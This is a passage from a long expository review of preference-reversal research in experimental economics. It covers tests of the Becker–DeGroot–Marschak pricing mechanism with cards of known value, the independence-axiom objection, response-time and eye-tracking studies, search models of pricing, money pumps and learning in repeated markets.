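| A prize won with a 50% chance | Riskier bet higher | Riskier bet higher |
| The chance of winning $30 | Safer bet higher | Riskier bet higher |
| The chance of winning $40 | Safer bet higher | Safer bet higher |

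Wherever the majority's ranking changed between two ways of valuing, at least half of the participants contradicted themselves, so these differences did not arise only because people had different tastes. In half of these comparisons, the share who contradicted themselves was reliably above one half, which is more than independent noise could produce if it usually left each person's true order intact.

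In Shubatt and Yang's model, people form an impression of how a bet compares with each possible price, and that impression is least precise where the comparison involves a large trade-off. People can easily see that a 0.25 chance of £50 is better than a sure penny and worse than £49.99, but they find it hard to compare with £14. The range of values that seem plausible to them therefore tends to include the prices that are hard to compare with the bet, and their answers drift towards that range. Since sums well above £12 are hard to compare with the $-bet but easy to compare with the P-bet, this drift should raise prices for the $-bet. In the model, people's underlying preferences obey expected utility theory and are the same in every task.

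The model offers a reason for bias that stable-value theories otherwise have to assume, but it may not fit every detail. If the hard comparisons centre on the middle of the range from zero to the top prize, people's prices for a 0.8 chance of £12 should drift towards £6. Most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants instead priced that bet above the value derived from their choices, which already averaged well above £6.

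Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that one could also explain the results by giving up the assumption that preferences are consistent across formats, so the experiment doesn't show that a single set of preferences exists. In both their model and the imprecision view, a person has a range of plausible answers, and the task influences which one they give. The two accounts differ on whether one answer in the range is correct.

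The intervals in Cubitt and colleagues' experiment did not shrink when people valued a bet again. This result doesn't settle whether people's values are vague or whether they read exact values poorly. Someone who reads an exact value poorly should be able to improve with further attempts, but these participants received no feedback or new information between attempts, so they may have repeated the same poor reading. A more direct check is to ask people to price something whose cash value the experimenter has fixed, because any error in their answers then can't come from a vague value.

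## Tests of the pricing mechanism on objects of known value

### Why an honest price pays best

Someone who misunderstands the BDM mechanism may state the wrong price for a bet even if they know exactly what the bet is worth to them. Experimenters can find out how often this happens by using an object of fixed value, such as a card that they will exchange for $2.

The owner of the card first writes down an asking price. The experimenter then reveals a random price, for example between $0 and $6. If the random price is at least as high as the asking price, the owner sells the card at the random price. Otherwise, the owner keeps the card and exchanges it for $2. The asking price therefore determines whether the owner sells, but not the sale price.

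| Random price | Owner who asks $1 gets | Owner who asks $2 gets | Owner who asks $3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.40 | $1.40 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $2.60 | $2.60 | $2.60 | $2.00 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

If an object is worth $2, an owner who asks $3 misses a sale at $2.60, and one who asks $1 has to sell at $1.40. Asking $2 avoids both mistakes and does at least as well as any other ask at every random price, so it is the best ask whatever the owner's attitude to risk. If all prices from $0 to $6 are equally likely, asking $3 costs the owner 8 cents on average and asking $4 costs 33 cents.

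### The two-dollar card

Plott returned to the subject of errors with the economist Timothy Cason. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (Cason and Plott 2014), they gave each of 245 students in a classroom a card worth $2. Each student wrote an asking price on the front, then turned the card over and removed a piece of tape to reveal a random price. The highest possible random price varied from $4 to $8.

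Only 41 students (16.7%) asked for a price within five cents of $2, and most of the others asked for more. The students then saw the result and tried again with a second card, and the share of correct asks rose to 31.1%.

Cason and Plott argued that some students had mistaken the task for a first-price auction, in which a successful seller receives their own asking price. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask for $2, since they would then get $2 whether they sold the card or not. If they ask for *a* and the highest possible random price is *L*, they expect to receive:

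2 × *a*/*L* + *a* × (1 − *a*/*L*)

This is greatest when *a* = (*L* + 2)/2. The best ask would therefore be $3 when the limit is $4, and $5 when the limit is $8. Under the real rules, the limit should have no effect.

Students asked for more when the limit was higher, and some said afterwards that they should receive the price they had asked for. Both findings fit the first-price misconception, although a high limit could also raise asking prices by suggesting that the card is worth more or by allowing careless people to make larger errors.

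Everyone knows the card is worth $2, so it is implausible that asks rise with the limit because people are constructing the card's value from the range of prices. An experimenter who saw the same pattern with a mug might have concluded that people were doing this. Cason and Plott concluded that mistakes can "masquerade as having been produced by nonstandard preferences". *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the limit also influences sellers' asks for real goods, so experiments with limits far above what real buyers would pay may have produced biased estimates.

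### Whether one misunderstanding is enough

If people price the card badly because they think they are in a first-price auction, they should price it well when they really are in one. *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) tested this by comparing the two tasks across four treatments. Its participants made even more errors than Cason and Plott's. Under the BDM mechanism, 7.9% asked for a price within five cents of $2 on the first attempt and 13.5% on the second.

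When participants saw the two tasks together, they treated them as the same, even though the experimenters had warned them that the tasks differed. Bull and colleagues concluded that the misconception needed to explain the BDM prices could not also explain people's answers in closely related tasks. People clearly misunderstand something, but the first-price misconception does not fully explain it.

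In *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) gave each of 269 students in Athens one of the two tasks. The card was worth €5 and random prices went up to €8, so the best ask was €5 under the BDM mechanism and €6.50 in the first-price task, for someone who doesn't mind risk. While pricing the card, half of the students had to remember one letter and the other half six.

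When students had to remember six letters instead of one, the share of asks under the BDM mechanism that were close to €5 fell from 15% to 5%, and the share close to €6.50 rose from 2% to 11%. Drichoutis and Nayga fitted models of both kinds of behaviour and found that asks under the heavier load were close to random, although the percentages look as if the extra load had caused the first-price misconception. The load had little effect on students who scored well on a reasoning test.

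### Recent experiments on understanding

Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, asked whether people who overprice objects still price them in the right order. At the University of Potsdam, 75 people received a virtual object worth 60 euro cents and another 75 received one worth 30 cents. The random prices ranged from 0 to 100 cents, and the instructions contained no examples.

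Few people stated the best price (13.3% for the more valuable object and 5.3% for the other), but the average asking price was higher for the more valuable object (73 cents versus 54). Späth concluded that the mechanism is unreliable for measuring a single object's value but can show which of two objects people value more. Each person priced only one object, so this result concerns groups and does not show that each individual would have ranked the two correctly.

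People who believed they were in a first-price auction should have asked for 80 cents in one group and 65 cents in the other. In both groups, the average ask was about two-thirds of the way from the object's real value to the price predicted by this misconception. Other errors must have been common too, because too few people stated the correct price for the averages to be explained by two-thirds of people having the misconception and the rest pricing correctly.

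People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to state the right price, which suggests that misunderstanding was part of the problem. Errors also cost people little money. Someone who asked for 80 cents for the 60-cent object lost only 2 cents on average.

However, weak incentives are unlikely to be the main cause. In a more recent online experiment, 2,575 people priced cards worth $1 or $3 after working through examples and comprehension questions. Of their asking prices, 15.5% were exactly right. Errors were about the same size whether people were certain to be paid, had a one in 500 chance of being paid, or knew that the payments were imaginary. The upper limit on random prices affected errors, as in Cason and Plott's experiment. For the $1 card, raising this limit increased the size of errors relative to the card's value.

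### People who understood the task

Critics had blamed the gap between buying and selling prices on misunderstanding of the pricing mechanism. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015) looked for people who clearly understood the mechanism and checked whether the gap disappeared among them.

In one experiment, 139 students in Zurich were randomly assigned to be buyers or sellers of a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs. Each student said whether they would trade at each of 21 prices from 0 to 20 francs, instead of stating a price themselves. The screen showed the consequences of both answers. About 70% of the students switched at the right point, between 8 and 9 francs. Buyers valued the card at an average of 8.43 francs and sellers at 9.01, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

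The students then did the same for a box of chocolates. In both parts, they also worked out what they would receive at every price, with a bonus for getting all 21 amounts right at the first attempt. Bartling and his colleagues counted students as understanding the task only if they priced the card correctly and made no mistakes with these amounts in either part. Among the 81 who passed, buyers still valued the chocolates at an average of 4.63 francs and sellers at 7.65. This gap is about four-fifths of the gap in the whole sample, where buyers averaged 4.78 francs and sellers 8.62.

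The result shows that a response mode can affect prices even when people understand the rules. It does not show that people constructed a value for the chocolates, and the researchers take no position on what caused the gap. Nobody in the experiment chose between bets, so the result bears only indirectly on preference reversals.

| Experiment | How participants answered | Counted as correct | First attempt | Second attempt |
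|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Plott | Wrote an ask | Within 5 cents | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| Bull and colleagues | Wrote an ask | Within 5 cents | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Drichoutis and Nayga, one letter to remember | Moved a marker along a line | Within 5 cents | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Bartling, Engl and Weber | Accepted or refused each price | Within 50 centimes | 70.5% | Not tested |
| Späth, 60-cent object | Entered an ask | Best possible ask | 13.3% | Not tested |
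| Späth, 30-cent object | Entered an ask | Best possible ask | 5.3% | Not tested |

The looser standard in Zurich explains little of the difference, because Cason and Plott's figure rises only to 23% if a price within 50 cents counts as correct. The list of prices may have made the task clearer, but a 2025 study by Brown, Liu and Tsoi found similar errors in several formats that were equivalent to the BDM mechanism and easier to think through. People often misunderstand the mechanism, but not inevitably. Späth notes that Burchardi and colleagues observed about 86% rational bids in a field experiment in Uganda.

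### When an honest price is not the best answer

A separate objection applies even to people who fully understand the rules. An owner who keeps the card gets exactly $2, but one who keeps a bet still has to play it. The random price and the bet then combine into a single gamble, and the asking price determines its possible payoffs and their probabilities.

This causes no difficulty if people obey the independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a half chance of A to a half chance of B, if the other half chance gives the same outcome in both cases. But many people violate it in experiments.

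In 1986, the economist Charles Holt pointed out that paying participants for one randomly selected task turns all their answers into a single gamble. If their preferences violate the independence axiom, the answers that make the best overall gamble may differ from those they would give to each question on its own. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that transitive preferences can produce reversals if people weight probabilities according to how the outcomes rank. They also proved that the experiments used to demonstrate reversals can elicit certainty equivalents only if preferences are linear in the probabilities. Expected utility theory meets this condition, but many of its rivals do not.

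For example, suppose a person cares only about sums of money but treats a chance *p* of getting at least a given sum as if it were *p*^1.4. A 0.8 chance then counts as 0.73, and a 0.25 chance as 0.14. The P-bet, a 0.8 chance of £12, is worth £8.78 to this person and the $-bet, a 0.25 chance of £50, £7.18, so they choose the P-bet.

If the random prices range evenly from £0 to £50, however, this person's best asks are £9.58 for the P-bet and £9.94 for the $-bet. The pricing task adds the chance of winning £50 to the chance of selling at a good price. Under this rule, an extra chance counts for more when added to a larger one, which favours the $-bet. The person makes a standard reversal without any noise, misunderstanding or intransitive preference.

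This is a serious objection to treating BDM prices as certainty equivalents. It explains reversals less well, because they were common in the first 1971 experiment, where the bets were imaginary and no payment rule combined the students' answers.

Experimenters also looked for payment rules that avoided the difficulty. Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, found that a substantial proportion of answers still violated asymmetry, the rule that someone who prefers A to B cannot also prefer B to A. Such violations can go in either direction, so they don't by themselves explain why standard reversals are more common.

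The ordinal payoff scheme that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used in 1990 provides a sharper test, because a standard and a non-standard reversal both lead to an even chance of playing either bet. Someone whose preferences violate independence might like that mixture, but they would have no reason to prefer one kind of reversal to the other, so the asymmetry between the two needs another explanation.

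Karni and Safra (1984), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Theory of Choice Under Risk*, argued that no experiment could overcome the problem they identified. That may be true of experiments designed to measure exact values whatever people's preferences, but the ordinal scheme needs only the order of the prices.

Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004), in *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, ran a further experiment with tighter controls for the economists' explanations. The pattern of reversals was inconsistent with all the best-known of these explanations, and with the assumption that preferences do not depend on context. Braga also regards the explanations of Holt and of Karni and Safra as contradicted by later experiments. The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Artefacts in experimental economics* (2000), treats the dispute as a rare economic controversy that experiments both started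 and settled.

### How much misunderstanding can explain

Overpricing alone does not produce a reversal. Suppose the P-bet is worth £6.80 and the $-bet £6 to someone who wrongly believes they will receive whatever they ask for. If random prices go up to £50 for both bets and the person is risk-neutral, their best asks are £28.40 for the P-bet and £28 for the $-bet. Both are far too high, but the P-bet is still priced higher. Späth's results suggest that pricing errors in general don't produce reversals either, since people asked more on average for the more valuable object.

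The order can change if the experimenter sets a different limit for each bet. With limits equal to the top prizes of £12 and £50, the same person should ask £9.40 for the P-bet and £28 for the $-bet, a strong reversal that results entirely from the misconception. Random pricing would have a similar effect. Experimenters can guard against both problems by using the same limit for both bets and by having participants price an object of known value first.

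Random pricing cannot be the main cause of reversals in Loomes and Pogrebna's data, because their participants priced similar bets very consistently. A systematic misconception is harder to rule out, though Loomes and Pogrebna doubt that it was the main cause. Stronger evidence against a misconception is that reversals remained common in experiments without the BDM mechanism, including those that used imaginary bets or the ordinal payoff scheme.

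Comparing these results with Shi's gives a rough idea of how much misunderstanding might contribute. Shi's participants valued bets through choices, which left less to misunderstand, and 43% of their answers were standard reversals. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 64% of participants made standard reversals. If misunderstanding caused the whole difference, it would account for about a third of the reversals in that experiment. But the bets and participants also differed, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

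Kim and Hoffman (2015) kept the BDM mechanism but let people watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions. The participants' selling prices were then consistent with their choices. Watching a lottery teaches people little about how the BDM mechanism sets a price, so the improvement probably came from a better sense of what the lotteries were worth.

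## Response times and eye movements

Prices and choices show that people contradict themselves, but not how they arrive at each answer. To find out, researchers have measured how long people take to choose and where they look while choosing and pricing.

### Why reversals take longer

Response times often fall as preferences get stronger (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019, *Revealed strength of preference*), so someone who takes a long time to choose the P-bet probably found the $-bet almost as good.

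Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, used this regularity to test a simple explanation of reversals, in which people choose the bet they value more, but their prices are noisy and tend to be too high for $-bets. If there were no noise and people added £5 to the price of every $-bet, those who valued the P-bet more by less than £5 would choose it but price the $-bet higher, which is a standard reversal. Only those who valued the P-bet more by over £5 would both choose it and price it higher. The choices in standard reversals are therefore harder than consistent choices of the P-bet, and should take longer.

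Overpricing the $-bet never contradicts a choice of the $-bet, so consistent choices of the $-bet include close decisions as well as easy ones and should take longer than consistent choices of the P-bet. Noise adds some non-standard reversals, which should also be slow, because small errors can change the order of two prices only when the values are close.

In the first experiment, 141 students priced 40 bets, chose between pairs of them and then priced them again. Some students priced the bets under the BDM mechanism and others under the ordinal payoff scheme from the 1990 study. Standard reversals took longer than consistent choices of the P-bet under both schemes. Non-standard reversals were clearly slower than consistent choices of the $-bet only under the ordinal scheme.

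After controlling for features of the bets and participants, the researchers found that choices in standard reversals took about 2% to 12% longer, depending on the payment scheme and the set of prices used. The 2% difference could be due to chance. Consistent choices of the $-bet took 13% to 17% longer than consistent choices of the P-bet, as predicted.

These results make it unlikely that reversals come mainly from hasty choices. They don't show that people's values are vague, since people in the £5 example have exact values and still make slow standard reversals. The delays are also small, so many reversals may involve fairly easy choices. That would fit Loomes and Pogrebna's finding that most people who made standard reversals had chosen the P-bet every time.

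### Replacing prices with rankings

In a second experiment with 215 students, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replaced pricing with ranking for two of three groups. One group ranked bets, six at a time, by how much they would like to play them. Another ranked them by the lowest price they would sell them for, without stating the prices. The third group stated prices under the BDM mechanism.

In both ranking groups, standard reversals became less common than non-standard ones. If ranking had only removed the overpricing of $-bets, the two kinds should have been about equally common, so ranking may introduce its own bias. The researchers suggest that people who don't have to state prices pay more attention to probabilities, which favours P-bets.

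Reversals still took longer than consistent choices in both ranking groups. But among students who had ranked the bets by how much they would like to play them, consistent choices of the $-bet were no longer reliably slower than consistent choices of the P-bet. The explanation predicts this pattern if ranking removes the overpricing but not the noise.

The valuation task also affected how quickly people chose afterwards, although the choice task was the same for everyone:

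| Task before and after choosing | Median time per choice | Choices of the P-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Stating selling prices | 13.4 seconds | 69% |
| Ranking by selling price | 12.5 seconds | 67% |
| Ranking by wish to play | 9.6 seconds | 66% |

Both ranking groups had practised comparing the same sets of bets, so practice can't explain the difference between them. The researchers think considering prices makes people focus on the sums of money, and that people then need time to overcome this focus when they choose. If so, the focus slowed their choices much more than it changed them.

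### Finding the direction of a noisy preference

If someone takes the P-bet six times out of ten, we can conclude that they prefer it only by making an assumption about noise. They might lean slightly towards the P-bet on those six occasions and strongly towards the $-bet on the other four, so that their average leaning favours the $-bet. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of a person choosing between a sure sum and a 1 in 20 chance of twenty times as much. This person's attitude to risk varies so that they choose the sure sum 60% of the time, even though the bet has the higher average utility.

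Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that noise is symmetrical. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that response times can take the place of that assumption, provided that people choose faster when their leaning is stronger. Suppose that the ten choices took the following times:

| Bet chosen | Seconds taken |
|---|---|
| P-bet | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| $-bet | 5, 7, 10, 12 |

Each choice of the $-bet can be matched with a faster choice of the P-bet (5 seconds with 3, 7 with 4, 10 with 5, and 12 with 6). In every pair, the leaning towards the P-bet was stronger. The two unmatched choices were also of the P-bet, so the average leaning must favour it. If the choices of the $-bet had taken 1, 2, 2 and 3 seconds instead, this matching would be impossible and the average leaning could favour either bet.

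In general, the method reveals a preference for the P-bet if, for every time *t*:

Pr(choosing the P-bet within *t*) ≥ Pr(choosing the $-bet within *t*)

To see why, let *v* be the person's leaning at the moment of choice, measured in utility and positive when it favours the P-bet. Its average is:

mean of *v* = ∫ [Pr(*v* > *s*) − Pr(*v* < −*s*)] d*s*, for *s* from 0 to infinity

Choices made within a given time are those in which the leaning was stronger than some level *s*. If the P-bet is ahead at every time, the expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is the average. The researcher doesn't need to know how long a leaning of a given strength takes to produce a choice.

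The method requires many repetitions. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues studied anomalies in choice by having 115 students make each choice 11 times, and the method revealed a preference in 89% of cases on average. In three other data sets, the method's condition failed for between 23% and 43% of choices, so the direction of those preferences remained undetermined. The method could also mislead if people habitually pick one kind of bet quickly, whatever its value.

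If someone prices the $-bet higher but has a revealed preference for the P-bet, the method could rule out noisy choosing as the explanation for the preference reversal. It would not show whether the prices are based on the same value as the choices.

### Where people look

According to scale compatibility, people give the prize more weight when they answer in money. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) tested whether people also look at the prize more. They tracked the eyes of 59 students who considered 60 P-bets and 60 $-bets, with the prize and the probability of each bet in separate boxes. Thirty students stated their lowest selling price for each bet, and the other 29 ranked the bets in sets of six. Both groups then chose between two bets at a time.

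| Group | Task | Looks at the prize, per bet | Looks at the probability, per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Pricing | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Pricing | Choosing | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Ranking | Ranking | 16.2 | 22.3 |
| Ranking | Choosing | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Students looked more at probabilities than at payoffs when choosing or ranking, but looked at both about equally when pricing. Reversals also differed between the groups, with prices contradicting 47% of P-bet choices and 5% of $-bet choices, and rankings contradicting 9% of P-bet choices and 46% of $-bet choices.

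The ranking screen showed six bets and the pricing screen only one, which could have affected how students looked at them. But the difference remained when the researchers counted only eye movements within a single box. A bigger problem is that students may have checked the prize because they couldn't enter a price above it.

Two studies from 2012 found similar patterns with buying prices. Kim, Seligman and Kable reported that people looked more at the sums when pricing and more at the probabilities when choosing. Rubaltelli and colleagues also found that people looked more at the sums when pricing, but that they looked equally at sums and probabilities when rating how attractive a single bet was.

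The link between gaze and individual answers was much weaker. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel estimated each student's certainty equivalents from 32 choices and compared them with the stated prices. On average, students overpriced $-bets by €4.41 and P-bets by €1.18. Each extra look at a $-bet's prize was associated with about 3.4 cents more overpricing. Students looked at these prizes about nine times per bet, so the looks would account for only about 30 cents of the €4.41.

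People also set higher prices for a $-bet when they looked more often at its probability. They may therefore have looked longer at bets they found hard to price, rather than raising their prices because they looked at the prize. The balance of looks between prizes and probabilities did not predict which choices would become standard reversals. The study gives good evidence that pricing shifts attention towards prizes, but much weaker evidence that this shift causes reversals.

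### Pricing as a search

Joseph Johnson and Jerome Busemeyer developed a model in which people price a bet by trying out different sums. A person thinks of a sum and compares it with the bet. If they prefer the sum, they lower it a little, and if they prefer the bet, they raise it. They stop when they can't say which is better, and report that sum as their price (Busemeyer and Johnson, 2003, *Computational models of decision making*).

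The starting point depends on the question. Buyers start near the lowest possible price and sellers near the highest, while people asked for a certainty equivalent start near the middle. The effect is easiest to see with the imprecision intervals used earlier, which ran from £6 to £9 for a P-bet with a £12 prize and from £5 to £17 for a $-bet with a £50 prize. If people stop as soon as they reach the interval, their prices are:

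| Price asked for | P-bet: start and final price | $-bet: start and final price |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | £0, £6 | £0, £5 |
| Certainty equivalent | £6, £6 | £25, £17 |
| Selling | £12, £9 | £50, £17 |

Someone who chooses the P-bet would make a strong reversal when selling but no reversal when buying. This fits the 1971 finding that reversals were more common with selling prices. In the full model, the comparisons are noisy, so prices vary, but choices and prices still use the same values and probability weights.

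The model also reproduces reversals between two kinds of price. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Sutton, one gamble offered an even chance of $96 or nothing and the other an even chance of $48 or $36. On average, people gave the second gamble a higher buying price but the first a higher selling price. The first gamble has a much wider range of possible prices, so the starting point affects its price more.

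If people in a hurry stop searching sooner, time pressure should keep their prices closer to the starting point, lowering buying prices and raising selling prices. In *Dynamic and distributional properties of prices*, Kvam and Busemeyer (2018) had 32 students price gambles either within five seconds or carefully, to within ten cents of the price they wanted. Both buying and selling prices were higher under time pressure. The data favoured an effect of time pressure on prices by a factor of about 5, but favoured the effect being the same for all types of price by a factor of about 26.

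Kvam and Busemeyer proposed a new model in which people imagine winning or losing and move their price towards each outcome as they imagine it. But in this model buyers still start with a bias towards low prices, so the higher buying prices under time pressure seem hard to explain with it too.

Loomes and Pogrebna's results are also hard to explain with the original search, because they don't fit a start in the middle. A start near the top could explain why people overpriced the P-bet, but the instructions avoided mentioning selling. If prices and choices came from the same underlying values, neither starting point explains why people's prices predicted their choices so poorly.

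### Whether a different process means a different preference

People seem to choose and price in different ways, but they may still have the same preference in both tasks. An infrared thermometer works differently from a contact probe and tends to read polished metal as too cool, so the two instruments can rank two pans in opposite orders even though each pan has a single temperature. Similarly, someone who looks at the prize while pricing may be constructing a value from it or reporting a stable value with a bias towards the prize, and their eye movements could be identical in both cases.

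Even if the search model is wrong about how people set prices, it shows that this gap in the argument matters, because two different processes can turn one set of values into opposite rankings. The response times of Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues support the same conclusion. Students who had ranked bets by how much they wanted to play them chose 28% faster than those who had priced them, but the two groups chose the P-bet almost equally often.

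Changing the process can also remove reversals. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that reversals disappeared when the experimenters made bets easier to compare with prices, and that a similar change had the same effect for delayed payments. This is easier to explain if pricing distorts a preference than if people have a separate preference that they use when pricing. But supporters of the weak reading of construction could reply that an easier comparison leaves people with less to construct.

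Eye movements don't show that choices are free of bias either. Students looked more at probabilities than at prizes when choosing, which could favour the P-bet just as looking at prizes could favour the $-bet.

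## Practice, markets and the stability of stated values

If people have stable values that they report badly at first, practice should bring their prices into line with those values. Experimenters can make people more consistent, but it is harder to show that the consistent answers reflect values people already had.

### Learning from a money pump

In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put 83 people through real money pumps. As Braga describes the study, participants said which of two bets they preferred and stated a fair price for each, knowing that they would have to make any trade their answers implied. Anyone who reversed went through a losing cycle of trades and answered again about the same pair, until their answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. Five of those 29 reversed on the second pair and none on the third. In the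 whole sample, the number who reversed on first seeing a pair fell from 29 to 16 and then to 7.

Nobody played a bet in this experiment, so participants' tastes had no effect on what they earned. They could end the losses by lowering the price of the $-bet, raising the price of the P-bet or changing their choice. They could learn from the pump that their answers should agree, but not which answer was wrong.

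Later studies by Cherry, Shogren and others, which Loomes and colleagues review, found that people became consistent mostly by lowering their prices for $-bets. This fits the evidence that $-bet prices are the main source of the problem. The lesson carried over to imaginary lotteries with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. But it also worked when experimenters only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples, and it lowered people's prices for other unlikely wins. People may have learned a general rule to ask less for long shots, without learning anything about how much they liked a particular bet.

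Practice slightly reduces reversals even without a money pump. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) had people work through the same six pairs of bets twice. Among those who faced a money pump after the first run, the average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60. Among the others it fell only from 1.89 to 1.68, although the average gap between the two prices in a reversal shrank from $4.79 to $3.41.

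### Repeated auctions

Ordinary buyers and sellers seldom lose money through such an obvious cycle. A better test of Plott's hypothesis is a market in which people trade repeatedly and see the results. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) used two kinds of auction. In the sealed auction, five people each wrote down an asking price. The person who asked least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four played theirs. In the falling-price auction, people dropped out as the price fell, and the last one left sold at the price where the previous person had dropped out. Another group used the BDM mechanism. Everyone priced each bet five times in a row, with feedback, and then chose between the two bets.

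The table gives standard reversals as a share of P-bet choices and non-standard reversals as a share of $-bet choices, for people whose earnings depended on their answers.

| Pricing method | Standard, first price | Standard, fifth price | Non-standard, first price | Non-standard, fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed auction | 75% | 28% | 8% | 33% |
| Falling-price auction | 62% | 31% | 73% | 64% |
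| BDM mechanism | 73% | 40% | 11% | 0% |

In the sealed auction, standard reversals fell from 27 to 10, while non-standard reversals rose from 2 to 8. Chance could easily produce the remaining difference. Plott cited the study as evidence that reversals go away with experience in a market. The asymmetry seems to have survived five rounds of the BDM mechanism, which would mean that repetition alone does not remove it. However, that group made only 20 choices and ended with four standard reversals and no non-standard ones.

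The usual asymmetry was absent from the start in the falling-price auction, which resembles a series of choices between the bet and a sum of money. It did appear among people on fixed pay, perhaps because they got bored. The price of one $-bet took four minutes to fall from $16 to $4, and anyone who dropped out early effectively set a high price.

Cox and Grether also found that people's asks followed the previous market price. This shaping effect, described earlier, would have pulled asks down in the sealed auction and may explain some of the fall in standard reversals. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) tried to separate shaping from learning about one's own preferences, and reported evidence of shaping in repeated auctions for lotteries.

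In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues removed the downward pull by letting the median ask set the price. If everyone moves part of the way towards the median, the asks bunch together but the median doesn't move, so any change in the market price must have some other cause. They had 175 students trade in 33 groups, with six rounds in each auction. The $-bet was a 0.19 chance of £18 and the P-bet a 0.81 chance of £4, and nobody played a bet until the end.

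| Prices used | Standard reversals, round 1 | Standard reversals, round 6 | Non-standard reversals, round 1 | Non-standard reversals, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

The total number of reversals did not fall for either kind of price. Markets mostly correct people whose values lie near the market price. But even among the 58 people who ended up asking close to the market price for both bets, there were 17 standard and five non-standard reversals.

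Practice changed the prices themselves. Averaged across the groups, the median seller's value for the $-bet fell from £5.40 to £3.83, which copying the median cannot explain. The average gap between median selling and buying prices for that bet shrank from £1.65 to £0.20. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, likewise found that market experience can remove the gap between buying and selling values. Because he gave people the experience himself, the result cannot be explained by consistent people trading more.

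People may stop asking for too much once they understand that haggling doesn't help. In the 2007 experiment, though, buying and selling prices converged but remained inconsistent with many people's choices. Two markets can therefore converge on a price that doesn't reflect the preference people express when they choose.

### Learning from the outcomes of bets

Cox and Grether's participants played bets after every round and those of Loomes and colleagues did not, which may explain why the asymmetry disappeared in only one of the two experiments. One of Cox and Grether's $-bets offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Someone who played it five times had a 52% chance of losing at least four times. Its partner, a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, had an 87% chance of winning all five times. If people lower their price for a bet whenever it loses, their prices for $-bets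 will fall whether or not those prices were too high.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two experiments with repeated markets. They found little evidence that people move their prices towards earlier market prices, but strong evidence that people lower their prices after bad outcomes. Some market exposure eliminated the usual pattern of preference reversals, but further exposure produced the opposite pattern, in which most reversals were non-standard.

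This result is a problem for the discovered preference hypothesis. People who are discovering a fixed value should stop lowering their prices when they reach it, but these participants kept lowering theirs past the point where their prices and choices agreed. If the experiments had ended a few rounds earlier, the results would have seemed to support the hypothesis. Its supporters could reply that a short run of losses misleads people and that they would recover with more experience, but they would then have to say how much experience is enough.

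People can also learn about bets without owning them. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2018), Kim and Hoffman had 42 people watch each of the same two bets played ten times and write down the results before deciding. Another 35 people decided without watching. Among those who chose the P-bet, people who had watched priced the P-bet at $5.16 and the $-bet at $4.41 on average, compared with $3.94 and $4.26 for people who had not.

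Individual answers improved less. Among people who priced the two bets differently, 9 of the 16 who chose the P-bet without watching made a standard reversal, compared with 7 of the 26 who chose it after watching. Non-standard reversals were rare in both groups (2 of 14 and 1 of 10), so most of the remaining reversals went in the usual direction. With so few people, some of the improvement could be due to chance.

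Kim and Hoffman suggest that people who have not watched the bets being played give too much weight to the P-bet's 1 in 36 chance of a loss. That is a reasonable explanation of how experience might correct a price, and neither market prices nor personal losses can explain the improvement. But the $-bet won two to four of the ten plays, depending on the session, and people who saw it win more often were more likely to choose it. They already knew the exact odds, so the demonstration seems to have influenced their preferences as well as helped people express them.

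### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in 2003 that people's prices for different products can be consistent with each other even when an arbitrary number influences them. They asked students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that much for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers stated prices 57% to 107% higher than those with below-median numbers. Yet nearly all the students priced a cordless keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

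The three researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. On their account, an irrelevant number influences the first price people give, and they then price other things sensibly relative to that first price. Loomes and colleagues note that arbitrary cues still had an influence when Ariely and his colleagues used repeated markets.

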